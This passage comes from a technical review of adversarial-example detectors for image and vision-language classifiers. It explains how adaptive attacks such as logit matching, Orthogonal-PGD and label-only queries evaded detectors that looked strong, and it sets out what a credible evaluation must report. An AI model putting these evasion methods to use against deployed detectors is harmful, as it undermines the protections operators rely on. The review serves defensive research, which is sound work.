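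Another detector, by Li and Li, applies principal component analysis to the activations of each convolutional layer and accepts an input only if a classifier at every layer accepts it. On ImageNet, the first layer's classifier had caught 80% of the examples from an older attack with no false positives. On CIFAR-10, an attacker wouldn't need to adapt to the detector, because the first layer's classifier caught 56% of CW examples with a false positive rate of 40%, and the full series of classifiers rejected 98% of clean images.

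Feinman and colleagues applied a kernel density estimate, the measure of crowding that GeoDetect also uses, to the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples were in a more crowded region than the images they came from, so the detector gave them less suspicious scores. The detector worked better on MNIST, where the adaptive attack had to increase the average perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, about the level at which people begin to notice it.

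The most resistant detector was another by Feinman and colleagues, which switches off random activations. Ma and colleagues later tested it against BIM. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed and, on its own, would have made the detector look fairly strong, because it still caught 60% of the examples. They then dropped the combined network and searched for images that many randomised copies of the classifier would all give the same wrong label, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this attack needed perturbations about five times as large as on the undefended network, but people still couldn't see them.

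### LID and gradients that lead nowhere

Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on their own LID detector by adding a term for the LID values to the CW objective, but it never succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attribute this to how LID is calculated. The gradient shows how the score changes with the distances to an image's current nearest neighbours. But as the image moves, other images become its nearest neighbours, so the gradient doesn't lead towards inputs with a low LID. The search failed even though suitable examples existed. One clue was that the attack failed despite having no limit on the size of its perturbation. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the image into a different one.

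Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and, without repairing the search, made examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2% with an L∞ budget of 0.015, or about four steps out of 255. The detector accepted 97% of these examples and 98% of clean images. Robust accuracy with detection was therefore about 5%.

Ma and colleagues had trained the detector on CW examples made with the lowest confidence setting, so it had probably learned to recognise examples that sit just past a boundary. They told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended LID only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. The result matters for studying adversarial examples too, because it suggests that a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks.

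LID is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a single conference, most of which tried to classify adversarial examples correctly rather than detect them. Seven masked their gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. They describe three causes:

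- A step in the calculation has no usable slope, for instance because it rounds its input. An attacker can substitute a similar smooth function when computing the gradient.
- The defence is random, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. Averaging over many runs gives a steadier direction.
- The calculation is so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. Rewriting the problem can avoid the long calculation.

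Gradient masking often shows up in a paper's own results. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them. If either does worse, its search is probably stuck. The same is true if a much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or if random guesses find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.

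### Imitating the logits of clean images

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's 2019 "odds" test adds random noise to an input and checks how the logits change. They expected noise to have little effect on a clean image but to partly undo an attack, raising the correct class's logit relative to the predicted class's. They reported detecting 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%.

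*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows why the test works so well on standard attacks. Apart from some rescaling, the test's score is the predicted class's lead over another class before noise is added, minus its lead afterwards. PGD keeps increasing the lead, so its examples start with an abnormally large one. CW stops near a boundary, so noise easily changes the label. The table illustrates this with made-up leads.

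| Input | Lead before noise | Lead after noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD example | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Low-confidence CW example | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 |

A threshold of 3 would catch both attacks, but an adversarial example could have a lead of 10 that falls to 9, and it would get through.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, searched for such examples directly. They calculated the average logits of clean images in each class, with and without noise, and made adversarial examples whose logits matched the averages for the target class. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that uses the same logits as the odds test. The next table shows the share of examples detected at an FPR of 5% and one noise level. The classifier was a 56-layer CIFAR-10 network and the budget was 8/255.

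| Attack | Odds test | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard objective (CW's loss) | 99.9% | 100% |
| Same objective, with noise added during the search | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Matching the logits of clean images | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The middle row is the adaptive attack that the odds test's inventors suggested. It accounts for the noise but still pushes for an overconfident wrong answer, so one of the two warning signs remains.

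Hosseini and colleagues then trained their network on the logit-matching examples. It caught 62.7% of new ones, but only 1.7% once the attack also targeted the retrained detector. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, these figures were 83.1% and 2.9%. Both the 1.7% and the 2.9% are lower than the 5% of clean images that the detector rejects.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiment is too limited to establish this, since it used one classifier, a small detector and 1,000 new examples per round. But it does show that earlier rounds of training helped the detector little against the next attack.

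Tramèr and colleagues independently broke the odds test on a different network. Their attack made an adversarial example's logits match those of a single clean image from another class. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the test detected 17% of the examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also accounted for the noise during the search, the test detected none.

### The other detectors among thirteen defences

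Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they studied, including the odds test. Under their attacks, each defence was much less accurate than its authors had claimed, even though almost all the original papers included an adaptive attack. Besides the odds test, four of the defences also detect adversarial examples.

One is a generative classifier that rejects inputs whose class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class. It uses several networks and a complicated score, but on CIFAR-10 all the networks start from the activations of one inner layer of an ordinary classifier. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a small perturbation that made those activations match those of a clean image from another class. Everything the system calculates from that layer then matches too, including the detection score, and the attack succeeded every time.

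This method threatens any detector that reads only a given layer and the layers after it. It is less clearly a threat to a detector that also reads earlier layers, because the activations there may still resemble those of the original image. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that matching the logits of another class is hard on an adversarially trained network.

Another of the four protects speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result agrees with the start of the full transcript. In the original tests, even an attack with no limit on its changes sometimes failed, which is a sign of a faulty attack. Tramèr and colleagues fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. Their median change to the sound wave was 46 steps on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector.

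Hu and colleagues' detector applies two tests that seem to conflict. Random noise must not change the label, which rules out images very close to a decision boundary, but a gradient attack must be able to change it in a few steps, which rules out images the network is overconfident about. The original adaptive attack summed four loss terms, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one would dominate. They also found that the PGD code left out the usual step that puts all gradients on the same scale. The cross-entropy gradient can be below 0.00001 when a network is confident and close to 1 when it isn't, so in some cases the attack could barely change the image. They defeated the detector by making an adversarial example that the network classified with high confidence, then moving it back towards the boundary.

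The most resistant of the four was asymmetrical adversarial training, which gives each class its own detector and trains it on adversarial examples made against it. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that it would withstand their attacks. The adaptive attack in its original evaluation had a small flaw. After fooling the classifier, it tried to get past the detectors of all the wrong classes, although only the predicted class's detector matters. Correcting this lowered robust accuracy with detection from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another, at an FPR of 5% and a budget of 8/255. Longer attacks with more restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the remaining robustness is probably real. But even 37% is less than an adversarially trained classifier achieves without a detector.

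### Why adding the two losses can fail

Several of these detectors had looked strong because it is hard to optimise an attack that fools the classifier and the detector at once. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the main problem "perturbation waste". An attack can use up its perturbation budget lowering a detector score that is already low enough, while the classifier still gives the correct label.

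Suppose we score an image on how well it fools the classifier and the detector, with positive scores for success. Image A scores −0.2 on the classifier, so its label is still correct, and +3 on the detector. Image B scores +0.1 on both. The sum is 2.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so a search that maximises the sum picks A, even though only B fools both.

A different λ could reverse that preference, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance. If λ is too small, the detector catches the example, and if λ is too large, the label never changes. The best value may also change during the search, because the classifier's gradient can grow thousands of times larger as the network becomes less confident. A researcher who tries a few values of λ and sees the attack fail may conclude that the detector is strong.

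Bryniarski and colleagues propose attacking the classifier and the detector one at a time. Each step of their selective attack works against the classifier if it does not output the target label, and against the detector if it does. But the classifier's and detector's gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step may undo the one before.

Orthogonal-PGD deals with this by removing the part of each step that would affect the other condition. Suppose the best step against the classifier changes two pixel values by 3 and −4, and the detector score depends only on the second value. The attack would keep the 3 and drop the −4, which for small steps leaves the detector score almost unchanged. The more strongly the two aims conflict, the shorter the remaining step. If the best directions for the two conditions are 120° apart, 87% of the step's length remains, but at 172° only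 14% does.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four detectors that no one had yet broken:

- Trapdoor trains the classifier to respond to hidden patterns, which are meant to lure gradient attacks, and rejects inputs whose activations resemble those the patterns cause.
- Dense-Layer Analysis (DLA) is Sperl and colleagues' network that reads the dense layers' activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's output with that of a second network, which sees a transformed version of the image.
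- SPAM doesn't read the layers. It looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, as programs that search for hidden messages in images do.

The table gives bypass rates as a share of all attempts to cause one randomly chosen wrong label. The FPR is 5% except in the last column. The tests used CIFAR-10, except those on SPAM, which used ImageNet.

| Detector | Reported by its authors, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031, FPR 50% |
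|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 37% | 100% | 72% |
| SID | at most 9% | 91% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM | 3% | – | 99% | 100% | 62% |

At the usual budget of about 8/255, every attempt got past every detector. Most still succeeded when the threshold was strict enough to reject half of all clean images. (The paper's text gives a success rate above 99.9% against Trapdoor at that false positive rate, but its results table gives 92%.) By contrast, Trapdoor had an AUROC of 99.4% against plain FGSM.

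DLA was hardest to evade at the smaller budget, where the selective attack did more than twice as well as Orthogonal-PGD. So the orthogonal version isn't always better, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying it blindly. The inventors of Trapdoor and DLA confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detectors. The SPAM result is weaker evidence, because the researchers rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network that was easier to attack.

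### What the failures had in common

Many of the detectors relied on incidental properties of adversarial examples, such as overconfidence, closeness to a decision boundary or, on MNIST, slightly bright border pixels. Hosseini and colleagues observe that a classifier can classify clean images well whether or not they have these properties. An attacker can therefore change the properties without restoring the correct label.

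Attackers defeated other detectors because they could optimise the detectors' scores directly. Metzen and colleagues' detector and DLA are themselves neural networks and have the same weakness as the classifier they protect. Carlini and Wagner found that such detectors were the least effective of the ten they tested. A defender can train this type of detector against adaptive attacks, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a game between attacker and defender. However, most of the detectors broken between 2017 and 2021 were not trained this way.

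Masked gradients hid some detectors' weaknesses for a while but didn't cause them. The LID detector, for example, had always missed high-confidence adversarial examples, but its inventors didn't find them because its gradient was hard to use in an attack.

The remaining explanation is the way researchers evaluate their own defences. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but the defences kept failing. Many researchers reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues did better with existing techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than the originals. Incentives probably matter too, because researchers can publish a detector when their own attack on it fails, so they have less reason than an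 outside attacker to look for a bug in the attack.

The published record may also make detectors look somewhat worse than they are, since failed attempts to break them are less likely to be published. Bryniarski and colleagues don't say whether they tried any detectors besides their four. But Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, and Tramèr and colleagues say they reported every defence they had selected, whatever the result. Carlini worked on four of the five studies, so they aren't fully independent. The odds test is the best check on this, because two separate teams broke it.

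### Would a real attacker know the detector?

Defenders can object that these attackers know too much, since a company can keep its detector's weights private. Hosseini and colleagues answer with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should be safe even if the enemy knows how it works. But the principle allows for a secret key, and a defender could argue that the weights are the key. Athalye and colleagues accept that weights may be secret, but think defenders should assume that an attacker at least knows the network's design and training method and can send it queries.

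How much the secrecy helps depends on whether examples made against one detector also evade another. Carlini and Wagner tested this by giving the attacker separate training data to build a copy of the defence, then trying the resulting examples on the real one. They reported these results for MNIST:

| Detector | Success against the hidden detector | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues' extra class | 98% | Perturbation of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for a hidden network without a detector |
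| Metzen and colleagues' second network | 84%, or 98% at higher confidence | 28% larger perturbation for the higher rate |
| Feinman and colleagues' density estimate | Still succeeded with only 5% of the training data | None |
| Feinman and colleagues' random switching | 90%, or 98% with a larger perturbation | 15% larger perturbation for the higher rate |

In the first row, almost all the protection came from hiding the classifier. The average perturbation was 2.05 when the attacker had the weights of an undefended network. Hiding the weights raised it to 5.1, and adding the hidden detector raised it only to 5.3.

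Keeping the type of detector secret may not help much either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that adaptive examples transfer between several detection methods, and that combining weak detectors makes evasion only slightly harder. Lu and colleagues attacked LID with high-confidence examples from another network, which evaded it even when the defender had trained it on the same attack at the same confidence.

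The defenders' case is stronger for larger images and networks. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner estimate that an example needs a perturbation about four times as large to transfer. Tramèr and colleagues say that transfer attacks are often weak because two networks with the same design can develop quite different activations. Even the best transfer attacks, they say, typically succeed less than half the time. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats it as an open question whether defences that fail against an attacker who has the weights could still hold against an adaptive attacker who doesn't. It examines nine defences against attackers of varying strength.

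Attackers who can send queries don't have to rely on transfer, however. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attack that uses only the final label can do as well as a gradient attack if it runs for long enough. Keeping the detector score private doesn't prevent such an attack when the service visibly refuses an input, because the attacker learns from each refusal that the score was above the threshold.

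## Do detectors built to face adaptive attacks hold up?

Researchers have since tested several newer detectors against adaptive attacks. The published results are often detailed enough to suggest whether a detector did well because it is strong or because the attack was weak.

### Attacking half of a combined score

Yun and colleagues tested RLT, which combines Recovery Testing (RT) and Logit-layer Testing (LT), against Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to keep its steps against the classifier and its steps against the detector from undoing each other. The table gives robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 for RLT and for BEYOND, a detector that passes altered copies of an image through a much larger network.

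| Detector | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 8/255, FPR 5% | ε = 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.4% | 99.6% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |

RLT had an AUROC of about 96% or more against every attack on the same network that wasn't designed to evade the detector. But at a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, two-thirds of the adaptive attacks evaded it. At the same FPR, BEYOND did better than RLT at the smaller budget and much worse at the larger one, so a test at only one budget could have made either detector look better, depending on the budget chosen.

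With a larger perturbation budget, attacks that ignore the detector become easier for RLT to detect, while adaptive attacks become harder. When Yun and colleagues raised the budget of detector-unaware attacks from 0.01 to 0.1, RLT detected them better. Those attacks probably use the extra budget to fool the classifier more thoroughly, which disturbs the layers more, whereas an adaptive attack can use it to evade the detector.

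Even 33.7% overstates the detector's robust accuracy, because an attacker who knows the whole detector can choose to attack only half of it. In a further test at 8/255, Yun and colleagues let the attack ignore one of the two scores. Robust accuracy fell to 17.1% when it ignored RT and 17.2% when it ignored LT, so the true figure is at most 17.1%. They may be right that these results show RT and LT pull an attacker in opposite directions, which makes it difficult to lower both. But an attacker could also try both versions on every image, and if the two versions failed independently, only about 3% of images would withstand both.

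The attack's objective may be part of the problem. Yun and colleagues describe an attacker who lowers RT and LT as far as possible while fooling the classifier. But RLT also rejects images whose RT or LT is abnormally low, so an attack that lowers them too far would be detected. It would do better to aim for the scores of a typical clean image.

Other attacks might also do better than Orthogonal-PGD. Bryniarski and colleagues' selective attack did better against DLA at ε = 0.01. Yun and colleagues don't report results for that attack against RLT, so RLT's 75.4% at the same budget could be too high.

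Yun and colleagues also give a proof that RLT separates adversarial examples from clean inputs. The proof assumes that every adversarial example has at least one score far from normal, but an adaptive attacker would look for examples whose scores are all close to normal. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that RLT still needs to be tested against attacks designed to violate their assumptions.

### Shuffling the inputs to Layer Regression

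Layer Regression predicts late activations from slices of three earlier layers. Mumcu and Yilmaz join the three slices in a random order each time the detector runs, to make it harder to attack. They then attacked it on ViT with a 200-step version of PGD that gave equal weight to raising the classifier's loss and lowering the detector score.

The AUROC was 78% to 81%, compared with 99% against ordinary PGD. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 80% catches about 32% of adversarial examples at an FPR of 5%.

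An attacker can usually defeat this kind of randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs. A few runs would probably be enough here, because three slices can be joined in only six orders. Mumcu and Yilmaz don't report an attack that averages over the orders, or a result without shuffling.

The results for different budgets suggest that the attack failed to find stronger adversarial examples that the larger budgets allowed. The AUROC was 81% whether the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255 or by up to 128. In two unrelated photographs, most colour values differ by less than 128, so the larger budget would let an attacker turn most of one photograph into another. The result should look much like a clean image of the wrong class, which Layer Regression would be unlikely to reject.

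Another possibility is that shuffling damages the detector. Mumcu and Yilmaz describe shuffling only at test time, so the small prediction network probably learned from slices in a fixed order. If the order changes, it may predict badly for clean images too, and the AUROC could fall to about 80% whatever the attack. Testing ordinary PGD with shuffling would settle this. Mumcu and Yilmaz call shuffling promising but say it needs further research.

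### Training a second network on attacks against it

RLT and Layer Regression learn only from clean images. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) instead trained a detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself. They left the classifier unchanged and added a second network, the verifier, which started as a copy of the classifier.

For each training image, they searched for a perturbation within 8/255 that would push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class, make the verifier less sure of the correct one, and give the image late-layer activations typical of the wrong class. They defined "typical" by recording a signature for each class, made up of the normal values of up to 256 activations. These were the activations that best separate real members of the class from adversarial examples that the classifier assigns to it. They then trained the verifier to give the altered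 image its original label while staying close to the classifier's output on clean images.

After training, the system doesn't need the signatures or inspect the classifier's inner layers. It uses only the outputs of the classifier and the verifier. The detector score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the class the classifier predicts. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 5%, the score is 0.95. Each class has its own threshold, which rejects about 5% of the clean images that the classifier assigns to that class.

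Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and verifier together, targeting a specific wrong class each time. Their bypass rate includes only examples that fooled the classifier, which were at least 96% of attempts. The next table gives results for PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and for a version of CW with an L2 budget of 3.

| Images | Attack | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
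| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 64.5% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | PGD | 80.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | CW | 71.5% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 79.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | CW | 87.9% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

The verifier stops many of the PGD attacks, but more than half get through. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches only 22% of the CIFAR-10 examples.

Part of the reason may be that the verifier is a weaker classifier than the network it checks. On the same clean CIFAR-10 images, the verifier was right 85.7% of the time and the original classifier was right 93.4% of the time. They must therefore label at least 7.7% of clean images differently, but the system rejects only about 5.5%. Some thresholds must be loose enough to accept images that the two label differently. An attacker can sometimes succeed by raising the verifier's probability for the wrong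 class enough to pass the threshold, even if the verifier still gives another class a higher probability.

CW nearly always succeeded on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the detector rejected a smaller share of CW examples than of clean images. The AUROCs of 64.5% and 71.5% don't show this. It can happen if most CW examples score higher than a typical clean image but stay just below the threshold.

The size of the perturbation budget may matter as much as the norm in explaining the CW results, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat as a limit on how well the verifier copes with different types of perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, PGD's changes have an L2 length of at most about 1.7, so CW's limit of 3 allowed considerably larger changes. STL-10 images are originally 96 pixels wide, and at that size the same L∞ budget allows PGD an L2 length of up to 5.2. The verifier took about four times as long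 on STL-10 images, which suggests that Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept them larger than the others. If they did, CW had the tighter limit on STL-10, which could explain why it was the easier attack to detect there.

The verifier did about equally well against two attacks it wasn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, the bypass rate was 57.5% for APGD and 57.1% for an attack that starts from AutoAttack's examples and improves them with PGD. This is limited evidence of generalisation, because both attacks also follow the gradients of the classifier and verifier within the same L∞ budget. None of the attacks was query-based. Each also aimed for one chosen class, and an attacker who would accept any of the nine wrong labels would probably succeed more often.

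### When attacked images look more normal than clean ones

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the verifier with four simpler detectors, each facing a PGD attack on its own score. MSP rejects images when the classifier's highest class probability is low. The energy score does something similar using all the logits. The other two are a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations and a logistic regression trained on activations. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

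| Detector | AUROC | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 57.2% |
| Activation regression | 3.0% | 98.0% |
| MSP | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55% | 100% |

An AUROC of 0.55% means that an adversarial example scores higher than a clean image in only about one of every 180 pairs, so the attacked images look more normal than almost all clean ones. The attack keeps lowering the score well past the threshold, so the images end up closer to the class average than real photographs usually are.

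An AUROC near zero is worse for the defender than one of 50%, because it means the attacker has a lot of control over the score. The defender could reverse the rule and reject images that look too normal, which would catch these particular examples. But an attacker who knew about the new rule could stop lowering the score once it reached the normal range.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler detectors, because only the verifier was trained on adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that training, the verifier's AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Without adversarial training, the verifier was therefore no harder to evade than MSP. The same training might have improved the other detectors too.

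Removing the activation signatures improved detection. On CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUROC against PGD rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, and the bypass rate fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. The pattern was similar on SVHN. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images. A likely reason for both results is that the search had to find examples that matched a signature as well as fooled the verifier, which made the training examples easier for the verifier. Easier training examples usually reduce a network's clean accuracy less but leave it less robust.

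The most successful part of this detector is therefore a network that learned to classify adversarial examples correctly. The part that used regularities in the activations made detection slightly worse.

### A single step that worked better than a hundred

GraphRectify, the method for moving a graph detector to a new network, trains on ordinary PGD examples, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it only against attacks that also target the detector. Its AUROC averaged 87.7% across four such attacks. Oddly, it scored higher against attacks that took more steps. Its AUROC was 83.6% against one-step FGSM, 87.4% against 20-step PGD, 88.5% against a 40-step CW-style attack, and 91.2% against a 100-step APGD-style attack.

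The longest search was the worst at avoiding detection, even though more steps should help an attacker, or at least do no harm. This is probably because all four attacks add the classifier's loss and the detector's loss with equal weights. Once the detector accepts an image, lowering the detector's score further gains almost nothing, but with cross-entropy the classifier's loss can keep growing. A long search can therefore let the detector's score rise again to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label. Bryniarski and colleagues describe the reverse of this mistake, which they call "perturbation waste".

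Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that weak attacks can't explain the results, because the attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%. But that accuracy shows only that the attacks fooled the classifier. An adaptive attack also has to get past the detector, and the figures suggest that theirs did this badly. Trying a few different weights in the attack would be a simple way to check.

With a fixed threshold, GraphRectify correctly labelled 71% of inputs as clean or adversarial. The paper doesn't report a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, so we can't work out how many attacks got through.

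### GeoDetect with an informed attacker

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect's k-NN and LID scores against an attacker who knows the vision-language model and the score but not which clean images the detector will use for comparison. The task was to match photographs with captions in two datasets, Flickr30k and COCO. The table gives AUROCs for attacks on the image embedding.

| Score | Model | Flickr30k, ordinary | Flickr30k, adaptive | COCO, ordinary | COCO, adaptive |
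|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | CLIP, convolutional | 100.0% | 67.8% | 100.0% | 74.5% |
| k-NN | CLIP, transformer | 100% | 61.2% | 100% | 68.4% |
| k-NN | ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| k-NN | TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 98.0% | 74.2% |
| LID | CLIP, convolutional | 98.5% | 83.8% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| LID | CLIP, transformer | 99.4% | 31.6% | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| LID | ALBEF | 95.0% | 71.8% | 91.8% | 89.9% |
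| LID | TCL | 90.9% | 77.2% | 89.3% | 88.7% |

On Flickr30k, GeoDetect's k-NN score was little better than guessing for ALBEF and TCL. Its LID score for the transformer version of CLIP fell from near-perfect to well below 50%. These results are hard to reconcile with Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' claim that GeoDetect is robust.

LID held up better in most other cases, but some of its results suggest the attack was faulty. When the attack targeted ALBEF's combined image-and-text embedding, the adaptive version was easier to detect than the ordinary one, with LID's AUROC rising from 74.3% to 89.8% on Flickr30k and from 79.9% to 92.3% on COCO. It also rose on both datasets for TCL. An informed attacker could have done better by using the ordinary attack. The cause may be LID's misleading gradient, which had already undermined Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack.

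For ALBEF and TCL, LID's settings also changed between the two tests, from 40 neighbours in a batch of 64 images in the ordinary test to 20 in a batch of 32 in the adaptive one. Some of the rise may come from this change, so comparing the two columns for these models doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

### What a credible adaptive evaluation must report

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far set three requirements for a credible test. Researchers should attack each detector directly, check that every example stays within the budget, and report how often the attack fools the classifier. These are sensible, but a test can attack the detector directly and fool the classifier almost every time and still be too weak, as the GraphRectify results show. A reader also needs the following:

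- The bypass rate, or robust accuracy with detection, at a stated false positive rate, as well as any AUROC.
- The worst result for each image over all the attacks, as in MEAD. The set should include the ordinary attack and attacks on separate parts of the detector, since either can turn out to be the strongest.
- Results for several weights between the classifier's loss and the detector's, along with attacks that handle the two separately, such as the selective attack and Orthogonal-PGD.
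- Checks for gradient masking, including results for longer searches, larger budgets and an attack with no limit on its perturbation.
- For a random defence, an attack that averages over the randomness, and a result with the randomness switched off.
- The attacker's goal (any wrong label or a chosen one) and the norm. If the tests use several norms, the paper should explain how the budgets compare.
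- The detector's settings and false positive rate, which should be the same in the ordinary and adaptive tests.

Researchers should also release their code and trained networks so people with no stake in the detector can attack it. Even a careful test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy for the images and budget it used.

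## Is detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them correctly?

A failed attack can't prove that a detector is strong, but a mathematical argument can sometimes limit what any detector could achieve.

To reject an altered stop sign, a system only has to notice that something is wrong, whereas to classify it correctly, the system has to work out what the sign was before the attack. For perturbations of the same size, detection can't be harder than classification, because a classifier that labels every attacked image correctly doesn't need to reject any. Many researchers have assumed that detection is much easier.

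Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, letting a system reject inputs at most doubles the size of the perturbations it can withstand.

The proof defines a system as robust on an image if it accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Rejecting the clean image therefore counts as a failure.

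### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a system with a detector is robust on a clean image x, with correct label y, at distance ε. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. We can build a classifier that never rejects and still labels x̂ correctly:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for any image x′ that the system accepts, and return the label of x′.

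In step 1, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x and the system never accepts a wrong label there. In step 2, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image first, but that does no harm. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be y.

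With ε = 8/255, the attacker can move each colour value by up to four steps. If a value of 120 becomes 124, the search covers 120 to 128, all within eight steps of the original. A detector that is robust at 8/255 therefore gives a classifier that is robust at 4/255.

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. If we send each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the valid message closer to what it received.

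The argument applies to each image separately, so the system's error rates limit the new classifier's. Suppose the system mislabels 5% of clean images, rejects another 5%, and is robust on 70% of images at ε. The new classifier then mislabels at most 10% of clean images, because it copies the system's label whenever the system accepts. It is robust on at least 70% of images at ε/2, because it can fail only on images where the original system fails at ε.

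### From a classifier to a detector

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be made into a detector that searches within ε/2 of each input for an image the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if one exists.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε and this detector accepts the result, x̂, with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the image halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier always outputs the correct label, y. The classifier can't give the same image both labels, so the detector can't have accepted x̂ with the wrong label.

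This direction lowers clean accuracy more, because the detector rejects any clean image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If the classifier is robust on 79% of images at 4/255, the detector is robust on at least 79% at 8/255, but it may reject or mislabel up to 21% of clean images.

### What the proof leaves open

The search is the weak point of both constructions. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to four steps in either direction, each has nine possible values, and the number of possible images has more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search might find a suitable image quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for a neural network.

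An efficient detector could exist where no efficient robust classifier does. If a camera hid a digital signature in every photograph, a detector could check the signature almost instantly and reject any altered image, but the check wouldn't show how to find the original. Researchers have also constructed artificial tasks for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, under standard assumptions from cryptography. The reduction doesn't imply that detection is hard for those tasks.

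Tramèr argues that this loophole probably doesn't help much in practice. The reduction needs no extra training data, and evidence in 2021 suggested that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, limited robust classifiers. Adversarial training could already make a network robust on every CIFAR-10 training image, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new images.

Later work complicates the argument because image generators can use computing power to produce more training data. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier used 300 million generated images and reached 74% in attack tests. Reaching a plateau near 90% is projected to take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the existing classifier. But that computing power goes into training, while Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation after it receives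 an input.

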